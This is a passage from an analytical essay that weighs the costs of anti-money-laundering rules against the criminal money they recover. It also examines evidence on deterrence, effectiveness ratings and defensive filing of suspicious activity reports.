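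Criminals spend some of their proceeds before anyone could seize them, so a recovery rate calculated on all proceeds includes money that even a perfect police force could not have confiscated. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that worldwide cocaine sales in 2009 produced gross profits of $84 billion, of which about $53 billion was available for laundering. The share available was 92 percent at the wholesale level but only 46 percent at the retail level, since small dealers spend much of what they make.

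The 100-to-1 ratio compares compliance costs with recovered money, which governments could count directly if they kept proper records. The ratio depends on a guess about worldwide criminal proceeds only because Pol's $3 billion figure for recovered money appears to be a percentage of that guess.

### Whose money is in the total

No national or worldwide total of confiscated money separates what AML rules helped to find from the rest. The statistics can include cash that police found in a car during a traffic stop, or a villa that detectives traced through an informant, even though no bank had reported anything. Some American forfeitures are penalties that banks themselves paid for breaking AML rules.

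The closest thing to a measure of what AML reports contribute comes from the criminal investigators of the American tax service, the IRS. Judge and Kashyap cite the investigators' finding that, over three fiscal years, the main suspect had a related Bank Secrecy Act filing in more than 83 percent of the investigations they recommended for prosecution. This figure overstates the contribution of AML reports by an unknown amount, because the filings include routine cash reports and a report in the database may not have told the investigators anything new.

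Confiscation totals also miss some of the money that financial information helps to recover. Several EU countries return much of what they seize to victims before trial, and Europol's confiscation figures leave that money out. The totals also exclude recovered taxes. From 2009, more than 100,000 Americans disclosed secret offshore accounts under programmes that offered lower penalties, and paid over $11 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. Judge and Kashyap take this partly as a sign of how much a well-run AML system could be worth, though the threat of tax prosecution may have contributed more.

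Because the errors run in both directions, the amount recovered because of AML rules could be higher or lower than the official totals. If the rules led to only half of the $6 billion recovered in the United States and the EU, they would account for $3 billion there, the same as Pol's figure for the whole world.

### Frozen is not the same as confiscated

The IRS cases that ended in convictions involved $7.7 billion in seizures, but only $225 million in forfeitures and $256 million in restitution to victims. Counting seizures as "money recovered" would therefore give a total about sixteen times as large as counting forfeitures and restitution. Much of the remaining seized money may still have been before the courts, and a few very large seizures could distort the total.

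Europol's finding that about half of seized assets are eventually confiscated is also rough, because it compares total seizures with total confiscations instead of tracking individual assets. Confiscation tends to come three to six years after seizure, so the two totals for any year mostly cover different assets. The totals also came from different numbers of offices.

Money frozen under sanctions can confuse the comparison further. Judge and Kashyap report that by March 2023 a group of Western governments had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion belonging to Russians under sanctions. A freeze requires no proof that the money came from crime, and the owner may get it back when the sanctions end. Adding this $58 billion to Pol's $3 billion would make AML rules look twenty times as productive.

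### Working the ratio again

The full calculation has three inputs:

cost per dollar recovered = compliance cost ÷ (interdiction rate × criminal proceeds)

By Pol's numbers, the cost is $300 billion and the money recovered is $3 billion (0.1 percent of $3 trillion), so the cost is 100 times the money recovered. A more generous calculation uses the 2023 LexisNexis cost total of $206 billion and Europol's recovery rate of 1.1 percent. The money recovered is then $33 billion, and the ratio falls to about 6.

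That lower ratio applies Europol's 1.1 percent, which goes with a low estimate of criminal proceeds, to a high estimate. This implies that governments confiscate about 0.04 percent of world GDP, more than four times the share that Europol estimated for the EU, and no one has observed confiscations that large. Applying the EU's 0.009 percent of GDP directly to the $83 trillion world economy makes more sense because it avoids any guess about criminal proceeds. The result is $7.5 billion, which may still be too high because many poorer countries probably confiscate a smaller share of GDP than the EU does.

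The table shows the cost of recovering one dollar for each combination. The last column uses the low and poorly supported figure for worldwide costs.

| Money recovered each year | Basis | Cost of $300 billion | Cost of $206 billion | Cost of $33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Pol's 0.1 percent of $3 trillion | $100 | $69 | $11 |
| $6 billion | American forfeitures plus EU confiscations | $50 | $34 | $5.50 |
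| $7.5 billion | EU confiscations as a share of GDP, applied to the world | $40 | $27 | $4.40 |
| $33 billion | Europol's 1.1 percent applied to $3 trillion | $9 | $6 | $1 |

All of these costs include any work that banks would do without the law. If banks would do half of the work anyway, every ratio halves. At 6 to 1, they would have to do about five-sixths of it anyway for the added cost to equal the money recovered. At 27 to 1, they would have to do 96 percent, which is hard to believe.

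Looking at one country avoids some of these problems, and the American figures show a much smaller gap between costs and recoveries than Pol's. The US government took in about $4.5 billion in forfeitures in 2014, and the Heritage Foundation put compliance costs at $4.7 billion to $7.9 billion, so each dollar recovered cost between one and two dollars. Using the LexisNexis total of $61 billion, which is for a later year and includes Canada, each dollar recovered cost nearly $14. The government took in more than the banks spent only if we use the $3.6 billion floor for compliance costs. Costs probably exceed recoveries in the United States too, but the available figures aren't enough to prove it.

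Whether the money recovered covers the cost of compliance is a weak test of the rules. Confiscation moves money from criminals to victims or the state, while compliance uses working hours that could have produced something else. If the rules deter crime, the comparison also omits their main benefit.

The 100-to-1 ratio is therefore too uncertain to quote as a measurement. A worldwide ratio in the tens is plausible, but it depends on survey totals that may be much too high. The evidence that authorities take only a small share of criminal money is much stronger. If Europol's €1.2 billion were at least a tenth of criminal proceeds, all the EU's illicit markets together would bring in at most €12 billion a year. But Pietschmann and Walker estimate that cocaine alone generated gross profits of $26 billion, or about €19 billion, in West and Central Europe in 2009.

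## Looking for benefits that seizures do not show

Supporters of AML rules can accept that governments recover very little criminal money and still argue that the rules work. In their view, the main benefits are making some crimes unprofitable and saving cases that investigators would otherwise have lost, and confiscation totals include neither. Good evidence shows that the rules change how some criminals move money and that investigators use the reports. Nobody has shown that the rules reduce crime, though the best available study could easily have missed an effect.

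### Four meanings of success

People mean different things when they say that an AML system works. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014), in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, their study of how the International Monetary Fund assesses countries, separated four of them:

- **Formal compliance:** the country has passed the laws that the FATF asks for.
- **Programme implementation:** the agencies exist and do their work, which includes collecting reports, prosecuting launderers and confiscating money.
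- **Programme effectiveness:** the system has brought the country closer to its goals than it would have been without it.
- **Outcome effectiveness:** the country has reached its goals, for whatever reason.

In the state that introduced yearly car inspections, passing the law is formal compliance, and rejecting 50,000 unsafe cars is programme implementation. If accidents then fall by 5 percent, the outcome has improved, but perhaps only because newer cars have better brakes. Programme effectiveness is the part of the fall that the inspections caused. Measuring it requires comparing the state with a similar one that has no inspections.

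Most of the evidence on AML rules is about laws and activity. Counts of SARs, prosecutions and even confiscations measure programme implementation. In their 2019 article, Halliday and colleagues judged that countries had largely achieved formal compliance and programme implementation, but called the verdict on the other two "very different". They were also struck by how little anyone had tried to evaluate the system. The IMF, the World Bank and the big finance ministries have large research departments, yet none had made a substantial effort to do so.

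### What the FATF's ratings measure

The FATF's ratings can't supply the missing evidence. Before 2013 they covered only laws and activity, and Halliday and colleagues knew of no serious research showing that countries with better scores had smaller laundering problems. Some very corrupt countries with huge flows of dirty money had received much the same ratings on core recommendations as fairly clean ones. Mauritius lost marks in 2008 partly because its regulations were not explicit enough about money transmitters and currency exchanges, though the assessors had not considered whether anyone was laundering much money through those businesses.

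The FATF's 2013 method added the separate ratings for effectiveness. Halliday and colleagues welcomed this, but warned that real outcomes might be so hard to measure that assessors would go back to judging activity. Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, concluded that the new method did not yet measure outcomes, because the FATF had labelled outputs and activities as outcomes. Convictions for laundering, for example, could rise because of better policing, more laundering or a change in how prosecutors write charges. Judge and Kashyap note that the FATF's 2016 report on the United States praised law enforcement, citing figures such as the number of laundering charges. Research by the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar suggests that in the 1990s American prosecutors often added such charges to minor drug cases, which made the sentences much longer.

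The evidence behind the ratings is also weak. In the IMF assessments that Halliday and colleagues examined, the assessors had no sampling plan for interviews outside government and relied mainly on officials to choose whom they met. Many of them only ever assessed one country. Judge and Kashyap add that government representatives at the FATF often work in AML, and that its 40 recommendations are not ranked by importance.

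The average effectiveness rating can fall without any country getting worse. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) reported that it fell from 30 percent in 2021 to 28 percent in 2024, and described this as a decline. But the FATF's follow-up reports don't rate effectiveness again. The average fell because the number of assessed jurisdictions rose from 115 to 178, and the 63 new ones must have averaged about 24 percent.

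### A tax on crime

The best argument for a system that seizes little is that it works like a tax. J.P. Koning made this argument in *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (Moneyness, 2023), drawing on a study of six Dutch operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia. Police arrested the coordinators between 2003 and 2011 and seized their financial records, including some detailed spreadsheets, so the researchers could work out what the service cost.

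A typical shipment was €300,000. The coordinator changed the traffickers' small notes into 600 €500 notes, which a courier could hide in a specially built suitcase. That exchange cost 3 percent, the courier took another 2 to 3 percent, and the air fare was about 0.5 percent. After adding the coordinator's pay, the broker's profit and the loss when police occasionally caught a courier, the researchers put the total at 10 to 15 percent, or €30,000 to €45,000 a shipment. A bank transfer would have cost about €1,500. Koning points out that the traffickers paid the difference even when nobody seized any cash. Some marginal traffickers will give up, and the rest may raise their prices.

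These are real figures, unlike the 10 percent fee in Levi and Reuter's example, but they don't show that AML rules caused the whole difference. A bank transfer leaves a record that police can obtain with a court order, so some traffickers would avoid banks even if banks never checked anyone. The sample contains six operations that used couriers and got caught, so it would not include a trafficker who had found a cheap way to use a bank. One reader pointed out in the comments that the researchers had called their own explanation for the use of such an expensive method speculative and incomplete.

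Laundering fees probably raise drug prices by a smaller percentage than the fee itself. Koning suggests that cocaine might cost around 15 percent less if traffickers could use banks and passed on all the savings. But traffickers pay the fee only on money that goes back to Colombia. If a kilogram sells for $100,000 on the street and $20,000 of that goes abroad, a 15 percent fee on the $20,000 is $3,000, or 3 percent of the street price. The effect could be larger if every dealer along the chain adds a percentage margin, but 15 percent is hard to reach.

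A trafficker deciding whether to continue cares about his own profit, not the broker's. Another reader objected that the criminal world as a whole loses nothing because the fee goes to other criminals, but that doesn't defeat the argument. However, the "tax" does support a second criminal trade, a drawback that an ordinary tax doesn't have.

Koning accepted that the costs to everyone else count too, but thought the benefits were probably impossible to prove. He also questioned the need for proof, since nobody does a cost-benefit study before making theft a crime. That argument is a good reason to make laundering a crime, but a much weaker reason to make every bank check every customer, just as a ban on theft doesn't justify a guard in every shop.

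Some specialists doubt that the tax has risen much. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* quotes one analyst who said that laundering did not appear to be substantially harder than before the rules. This is only an impression, and a record of launderers' fees over several decades would be better evidence than either it or six Dutch cases.

### What investigators do with the reports

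Investigators use the data. In the same review that estimated compliance costs at eleven banks, GAO surveyed more than 5,000 staff at the six federal agencies that use FinCEN's database most about their work from 2015 to 2018. According to Judge and Kashyap, most respondents at every agency had used the reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72 percent had used them in existing ones. The sample was designed to represent these agencies' staff as a whole, so the result is much more reliable than a collection of success stories.

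The reports also have uses that nobody planned when Congress wrote the law. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FinCEN searched 7,000 reports and found 454 about transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials or people under sanctions. Most of the 454 mentioned FinCEN's earlier alerts, which suggests that banks had read and acted on them. FinCEN could then warn other firms about the methods it had found, such as wire transfers to the oligarchs' children.

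But police may use a report they don't need. A detective already investigating a builder might add two reports about his cash deposits to the file, although his bank records would have shown her the same thing a week later. The survey counts that as use, just as it counts a report that gave the police their first lead.

The tax investigators found that 83 percent of their main suspects had a related filing, but they had no comparison group. The figure would mean little if 70 percent of similar business owners who were never under suspicion also had a filing, and it would be impressive if only 5 percent did.

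A proper test would give some investigators access to the reports later than others and compare how their cases turned out. None of these figures comes from such a test. In *Deep Impact?*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, had no doubt that reports helped law enforcement identify financial crime, but it found little evidence of how much.

Leaks give a rough idea of what the reports miss. By 2016, banks had been checking customers for decades. That year, journalists obtained more than 11 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a law firm in Panama that set up shell companies, which have no real business of their own. Judge and Kashyap report that the leak helped 24 jurisdictions recover at least $1.36 billion in taxes and penalties.

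### What happens when the rules change

A few researchers have tried to measure the rules' causal effects directly. Some tested whether firms and customers comply, which they must do before the rules can reduce crime.

For the experiments in *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked firms that set up companies for clients for a shell company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to verify their customers' identities. Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A customer could therefore get around the checks by emailing a few firms, at least in the early 2010s, when the experiments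 took place.

*How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) studied customers of cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade Bitcoin and similar assets for ordinary money. In 2019 the FATF told countries to make exchanges check customers who trade $1,000 or €1,000 or more. Some countries adopted that threshold, while the United States and Australia required checks on all customers. Nershi looked for an unusual number of trades just below the threshold from July to early September 2020.

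The excess appeared for most kinds of trade on exchanges that used the threshold, but not on exchanges that checked everyone or no one. Nershi describes it as two to three times the expected number of trades, and eight times for Bitcoin against the yen. These multiples look too high, because her formula divides the excess over ten narrow price bands by the expected number of trades in only one band. Measured against the expected trades in all ten bands, the excess would be about 20 to 30 percent, and 80 percent for Bitcoin against the yen. The main finding still holds, and it fits what happened in the British Virgin Islands, which introduced the threshold during the study. There, the share of Bitcoin trades in the $10 just below $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with unregulated exchanges, though Nershi had only a few days of data from before the change.

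The check was free and customers had to pass it only once, so those who avoided it must not have wanted to give their names. Some were probably criminals, while others may just have wanted privacy. The rule mattered to both groups, as the tax argument requires, but avoiding it cost them almost nothing.

Evidence from American property is less clear. From 2016 the Treasury made title insurers in some areas report the real owners behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala estimated that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70 percent, which would mean most of those buyers had wanted secrecy. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi later studied the same policy and found no discernible effect, so the 70 percent estimate is not safe to use until the disagreement is resolved.

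There is better evidence that stricter rules drive dirty money out of banks. Colombia introduced new controls on drug money in 2008. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, found that bank deposits then fell, as intended, in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking. But because banks lend out deposits, lending to businesses with no connection to drugs fell too.

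Money that leaves one channel can turn up in another. In 2009 Caribbean financial centres such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands tightened their rules after a round of mutual evaluations. *Unintended Consequences of Anti-Money-Laundering Regulations* (Colella, Maskus and Peri, 2026) compares American counties with many links to these places to counties with few. RFBerlin's summary of the study, *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, reports that the counties with many links lost 3 percent of their offshore links and gained 0.6 percent more businesses. The new businesses had few workers and unusually high revenue per worker, as front companies do, and cash purchases of property became more common. The effect was strongest in counties with drug trafficking. Scaled up to the whole country, the effect came to about 47,000 extra firms worth $14 billion.

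The $14 billion figure is a rough estimate of what the firms were worth, not of how much launderers moved in a year, so a summary from the Università della Svizzera italiana is misleading when it compares the figure with yearly drug sales. The exposed counties were mostly on the coasts and in financial centres, and they may have recovered from the 2009 recession differently from other counties. But an ordinary recovery would not easily explain so many firms with high revenue and hardly any staff. Displacement is consistent with the tax argument, because running a fake restaurant costs money, but it means that a fall in laundering in one place can't count as an overall fall.

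*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) is the study that comes closest to measuring an effect on crime. It uses FATF evaluations as a kind of experiment, which is possible for two reasons. The FATF sets its evaluation schedule years ahead, mostly in the same order as the previous round, so the date of a country's evaluation has little to do with current events there. Countries also make more than 85 percent of their improvement in compliance scores during the three years of evaluation and follow-up. The study matched each evaluated country with five similar ones that the FATF was not evaluating at the time, and followed them all from two years before the evaluation report to four years after it.

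Detected money laundering cases rose by 31 percent, although the abstract by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny on a co-author's website gives 37 percent. Corruption, bribery and fraud cases did not change measurably. Neither did the retail prices of heroin and cocaine, overdoses, drug treatment or any measure of human trafficking.

The 31 percent figure shows that pressure from the FATF makes governments pursue laundering cases. But investigating and prosecuting are part of implementing the programme, so the figure measures activity, not results. The drug prices are more relevant to the tax argument, which predicts that they will rise, but the rise might be too small to see, as the example with the $3,000 fee suggests.

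Fracassi and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a measurable effect as proof that the rules fail. Crime data are poor, four years may be too short, and stricter rules can uncover more crime while also deterring it. The change they studied was also small. An evaluation raised a country's average compliance score by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 4, roughly an eighth of the range. If a complete AML system cut crime by 10 percent and the effect grew steadily with the score, one evaluation would cut crime by a little over 1 percent, which is too little for any country's crime statistics to detect reliably.

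The economic effects were easier to see. Trade with other countries fell by 3.7 percent on average, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent. The real loss of trade may be smaller, because some of that trade may have existed only on paper. Launderers use false export invoices to explain money coming into a country, and exports fell more than imports.

### Two attempts to add up everything

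In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) attempted a full cost-benefit analysis for the European Union. He and his colleagues asked ministries, supervisors and other authorities in 27 member states for figures. So few could answer that he combined the replies into one imaginary country of 10 million people. Its AML policy costs about €44 million a year. The private sector's duties account for €22 million of this and supervision for €14 million. The rest goes to the financial intelligence unit, police, courts, prisons and policy staff.

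The only benefit Ferwerda could estimate was confiscation, at €474,000 a year. The figure is low partly because he tried to count only what the policy added. Most people convicted of laundering had laundered the proceeds of their own crimes, and the state could have confiscated that money for the original crime anyway. So he counted only the share of convictions for laundering other people's money. He left five other benefits as "unknown", including less laundering and fewer of the crimes that produce dirty money.

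The costs are about 93 times the measured benefit. This is close to Pol's ratio of 100 only by coincidence, so it doesn't support Pol's figure. Several of the costs rest on one country's answer. The private sector's €22 million comes from a single Dutch estimate for 2007, and the range for supervision runs from €0.3 million to €112 million. The total may well be too low, since it comes to €4.40 per person, while the $3.6 billion floor for American banks alone comes to about $11 per person. Ferwerda describes the numbers as illustrations, but his analysis does establish that a government can estimate most of the costs of AML policy and almost none of the benefits.

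Britain introduced its anti-money-laundering rules to fight drug trafficking and organised crime. The rules cost billions of pounds, and in *Is the UK's anti-money laundering regime "worth the candle"?*, Sproat (2023) argues that they have had no significant effect on the level of trafficking or on what organised criminals earn. Sproat tentatively concludes that the system is not worth it. However, the public data used were far from ideal, and trafficking might have grown faster without the rules. Sproat also judges the system by its original aims, which leaves out benefits such as help with sanctions. Sproat doesn't conclude that abolition is the only option. Britain could instead spend much more on the agencies that use the reports, so that they have time to act on them.

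### How much crime the rules would have to prevent

If nobody can measure the benefit, it still helps to know how large it would have to be. The calculation needs three numbers:

required fall in crime = yearly cost ÷ (criminal proceeds × harm per dollar of proceeds)

With Pol's figures, the cost is $300 billion and criminal proceeds are $3 trillion. If each dollar of proceeds does one dollar of harm, the rules must cut crime by 10 percent to pay for themselves. (Strictly, the $3 trillion is what criminals earn with the rules in place. The rules would have had to prevent another $300 billion, which is 9 percent of the $3.3 trillion that criminals would have earned without them.)

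The figure of one dollar of harm per dollar of criminal income is only a convenient assumption. Selling $1,000 worth of fake handbags may do much less than $1,000 of harm, while making $1,000 from trafficking people probably does far more. The table shows the required fall for different levels of harm and for each of the three estimates of worldwide cost.

| Yearly cost | $0.50 of harm per dollar | $1 of harm per dollar | $2 of harm per dollar |
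|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| $206 billion | 14% | 7% | 3.4% |
| $33 billion | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

These percentages would be lower if they left out the work that banks would do anyway, and higher if they included customers' time and the harm from closed accounts.

The threshold is lower for individual countries if the lower cost estimates are right. American compliance costs of $3.6 billion to $7.9 billion are 1 to 2 percent of Pol's $364 billion figure for American criminal proceeds. With the LexisNexis total of $61 billion, the threshold rises to 17 percent. In Ferwerda's imaginary country, the unknown benefits need to be worth about €43.7 million. If its people earn an average of €30,000 and criminal proceeds are between 0.9 and 3.6 percent of GDP, a fall in crime of 0.4 to 1.6 percent would be enough.

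A 1 percent fall in crime is easy to believe, but a 10 percent fall would require criminals to respond strongly to the tax. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that about three-quarters of criminal proceeds are available for laundering. If AML rules took 10 percent of that money, criminals would lose about 7.5 percent of their income, and crime would have to fall by 1.3 percent for every 1 percent of income lost. But most launderers seem to handle their own money and pay no fee. If only a third of the money lost the 10 percent, criminals would lose 2.5 percent of their income, and crime would have to fall by 4 percent for every 1 percent lost. That is a large response to expect from people who already risk prison. Arrests that depended on AML reports would make up some of the difference, but nobody knows how many there are.

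Judge and Kashyap are more confident than these numbers justify. They say there is "no doubt" that the American system makes a difference in deterring crime, though most of their evidence is about how often agencies use the reports. Their broader claim that the system is better than no rules at all is easier to accept. If banks could openly take suitcases of drug money, police would lose many of their records and traffickers would save the cost of couriers. The system could still cost more than it is worth, and Judge and Kashyap don't claim to have settled that question. They also think the system falls far short of what is possible, partly because the United States demands so much information from banks while letting companies and trusts hide their owners. They want the government to set a separate measure for each aim, such as catching criminals or stopping terrorist financing, and people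 from outside the AML field to review the whole system periodically.

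## How fear of penalties produces more reports and less information

Suspicious activity reports help investigators most when banks are selective about what they report, but the law gives banks little reason to be selective. Regulators may fine a bank for missing a customer who turns out to be a launderer, while reporting an innocent customer costs the bank only the paperwork, because the customer can't sue. So when a compliance officer is unsure, filing is the safe choice. Defensive reporting is filing mainly to avoid a penalty rather than because the suspicion is strong.

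### Takáts's model

The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out when this incentive does harm. His title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody believed him when the wolf came. In the model, a payment passes through a bank, and it may or may not be laundering. Then four things happen:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it learns whether the payment looks suspicious or ordinary. This signal is usually right but never certain.
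2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it something more.
3. The authority sees only whether there is a report, not how suspicious the bank was. It decides how hard to investigate, and each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.
4. If the authority uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000 payments, 20 of them laundering, and its signal is right 90 percent of the time. Then 116 payments look suspicious, of which 18 are laundering and 98 are innocent. The other 884 look ordinary, although 2 of them are laundering. Monitoring costs $20 per payment, and each report costs $100. The authority has a 1 percent chance of uncovering the truth about any payment the bank didn't report.

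The bank will report an ordinary-looking payment if

chance that it is laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

The chance that it is laundering is 2 in 884, so the left side stays below $100 until the fine reaches $4.42 million. If the fine is less than about $176,000, monitoring costs the bank more than it saves in fines, so the bank does better not to check anyone. Between those two amounts, the bank monitors everything and reports the 116 suspicious payments, which is what the authority wants.

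If the penalty is above $4.42 million, the bank reports all 1,000 payments. The authority then learns nothing from the reports, so it has to spread its effort evenly. In the model, the authority's best effort on each payment is proportional to the chance that the payment is laundering. With 116 reports, it would uncover the truth about 69 percent of the reported payments, compared with about 9 percent with 1,000 reports. The total effort is the same in both cases, equal to about 88 complete investigations, but with 1,000 reports the authority catches fewer than 2 of the 20 launderers instead of about 12. It would have caught just as many with no reports, and the bank has spent $120,000 on monitoring and filing.

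Takáts calls this the "information Laffer curve", after the curve that shows tax revenue falling once tax rates get too high. As the fine increases, prosecutions first rise, then fall back to their original level.

In practice, banks don't report every payment, so any dilution is only partial. Suppose investigators have time to open 100 reports. If banks file 200 reports containing 40 real cases, the investigators find about 20. After a few large fines, the banks file 1,000 reports containing 60 real cases, and the investigators find about 6. The 800 extra reports contain 20 more real cases and 780 false alarms.

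This example assumes investigators choose reports at random. If they could sort the 1,000 well enough that one in five of those they opened was real, they would find 20 again. With perfect sorting they would find all 60. The argument therefore depends on how well investigators can judge the strength of a suspicion from the report. Takáts assumes they learn only that the bank filed it. That is too strong, because a real SAR includes a written account of what the bank saw, though a short form can't contain everything the bank knows about a customer.

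The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The authority will then investigate more, so the bank is more likely to be caught and the same fine puts more pressure on it to report. In the example, a 40 percent increase in investigation lowers the upper limit on the fine from $4.42 million to about $3.2 million. Takáts suggested that Congress may have erred by raising penalties after September 2001.

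Cheap reporting is dangerous for a similar reason, because only the filing cost discourages useless reports. If a report in the example cost less than about $2.55, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor its customers would also make it report all of them. Takáts therefore proposed charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also proposed lower fines and a fine-free period for banks that report well.

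### Filings, fines and prosecutions

The early American figures fit the model. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Bank filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet federal prosecutions for money laundering declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks increasingly believed the way to avoid trouble was "to file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

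A few trends in one country over eight years are still thin evidence. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and Takáts had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same. His comparison is also hard to extend to the present. GAO found in 2024 that the United States had no comprehensive data on the outcomes of its efforts against illicit finance, because several agencies each collect their own.

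Filings rose from 60,000 in 1996 to 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap give 280,000 for 2002 and 1.7 million for 2014. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for 2025, apparently from the same series. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) has higher figures, 4.3 million for fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. It is unclear why the two series differ by about 700,000 a year, but both grew by 12 to 14 percent over those three years. The government introduced the form in 1996, so measuring from that year exaggerates the increase.

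If fear of penalties drives filing, the number of reports should jump after a very large penalty. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over laundering and sanctions failures, including its handling of Mexican drug money. There were six times as many filings in 2014 as in 2002, but so much else happened in those twelve years that the increase is weak evidence that the HSBC penalty had an effect.

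In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay $3.09 billion. *TD Bank's $3 Billion Hit* (Kutler, 2024) reports that the bank had left trillions of dollars in transactions unmonitored each year and thousands of suspicious activity reports unfiled. Regulators also capped its growth, and FinCEN imposed an outside monitor for four years. The deputy attorney general told every bank compliance official in America to study the case.

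In 2025, the first full year after the penalty, banks and credit unions filed 7.7 percent more SARs than in 2024. But the Forvis Mazars figures imply that all other firms filed about 8.4 percent more, so banks did not react more strongly than casinos or money transmitters. FinCEN counted 4.8 million total filings in the fiscal year that began in the month of the penalty, up only slightly from 4.7 million the year before. These figures show no sign of a surge, though the penalty may have frightened other kinds of firm too, and the large banks may already have been filing everything they could justify.

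The failures at TD Bank also differ from the one in Takáts's model. A bank that monitors its customers properly can avoid penalties like TD's without reporting doubtful cases. Takáts describes something closer to an examiner asking a bank why it closed a particular alert without filing a report.

Italy provides a better test of whether pressure makes reports worse. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that inspectors had visited with changes at banks they had not. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't rule out dilution, because real cases can rise in number while falling as a share of reports, as in the example with 1,000 reports,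 where they rose from 40 to 60. An Italian inspection is also a much milder threat than a billion-dollar penalty, and the model predicts that moderate pressure will improve reporting.

### How many reports anyone follows up

The Bank Policy Institute's study of compliance costs covered 19 large American banks, which in 2017 reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Among the banks that kept track, the median bank received follow-up questions from law enforcement on 4 percent of its SARs. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a bank lobbyist's 2018 statement to the Senate, put the share with any follow-up below 10 percent, and close to zero for some kinds of report.

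Banks can only count the follow-ups they know about. An agent who finds what she needs in a SAR in FinCEN's database has no reason to call the bank, so the 4 percent follow-up rate understates how often SARs are used. The figure also comes from banks that want fewer duties.

The European figure is higher. EU countries received almost a million reports in 2014, and investigators looked further into only about 10 percent, according to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework*. More than 65 percent of the reports came from Britain and the Netherlands, so the EU average mostly describes those two countries. Europol found that the 10 percent share had hardly changed since 2006, although the number of reports kept rising. The authorities therefore investigated more reports each year, which the fixed capacity in the example would not have allowed, but nobody knows whether the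 extra investigations caught anyone.

Low follow-up rates don't by themselves show that banks file defensively. If each report is a tip about a rare crime and takes little effort to file, most reports will lead nowhere even when banks choose them carefully. A success rate that fell as the number of reports grew would be evidence of dilution, and figures from the American tax investigators weakly suggest such a fall. Kutler cites a calculation by Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that about 372 of the tax service's 2,676 criminal investigations in one year, or 14 percent, started with a Bank Secrecy Act report. In fiscal 2025 the share was 11.7 percent. These figures cover only one agency, and the mix of cases could easily explain the difference.

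The Egmont Group is the international association of financial intelligence units, which receive the reports. Its *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (January 2026) found that defensive or poor-quality reports, particularly from outside finance, made it harder for the units to produce useful intelligence. It also mentioned limited resources and weak feedback to the firms that file.

### More fraud, more firms and better software

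Reports may have increased because firms have more to report. Judge and Kashyap list fraud and better detection technology as possible causes, and say that available data can't separate them from defensive filing. Some categories of reports do seem to follow real events. According to Orrick (2026), FinCEN counted 29,266 reports linked to suspected human smuggling in 2024 and 11,018 in 2025, a 62 percent drop that coincided with a fall in illegal crossings of the Mexican border. Firms that filed out of habit or fear would not have cut back so quickly. But FinCEN notes that money services businesses filed about 97 percent of these reports, so they are weak evidence about banks.

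Governments have also required more types of firms to file SARs. Firms other than banks and credit unions filed about 1.9 million in 2025, nearly half the total, and many of them did not have to file in 1996. New types of filers account for much of today's total, but not for the growth at banks. Banks and credit unions alone filed about 2.2 million SARs in 2025, some 36 times as many as all filers in 1996.

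The strongest objection to Takáts is that software changes how investigators use reports. Investigators in his model have to choose which reports to open, but real investigators often start with a suspect and search for the name. Agencies made 63.9 million searches of Bank Secrecy Act data in fiscal 2025, 61.4 million of them through systems connected to their own. For this kind of search, another million reports add almost no work and might include the one that matters. Software may also be able to combine weak signals, such as five reports from different banks about the same address, none of which would have justified opening a case on its own.

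The harm from dilution therefore depends on how investigators use the reports. The tax investigators' figures suggest that they look up known suspects much more often than they start from a report. In fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had a related filing, but only 11.7 percent had begun with one. Dilution does the most harm to the cases that begin with a report, because they include crimes that nobody would otherwise have noticed, for which reports are most useful.

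However, software also makes reports cheaper to write, which removes the only cost that discourages banks from filing useless ones. The problem gets worse if the authorities' software can't sort reports as quickly as the banks' software produces them. The largest filers have the most influence over the result, since the top ten filed about 45 percent of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN (2025).

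### The $10,000 threshold

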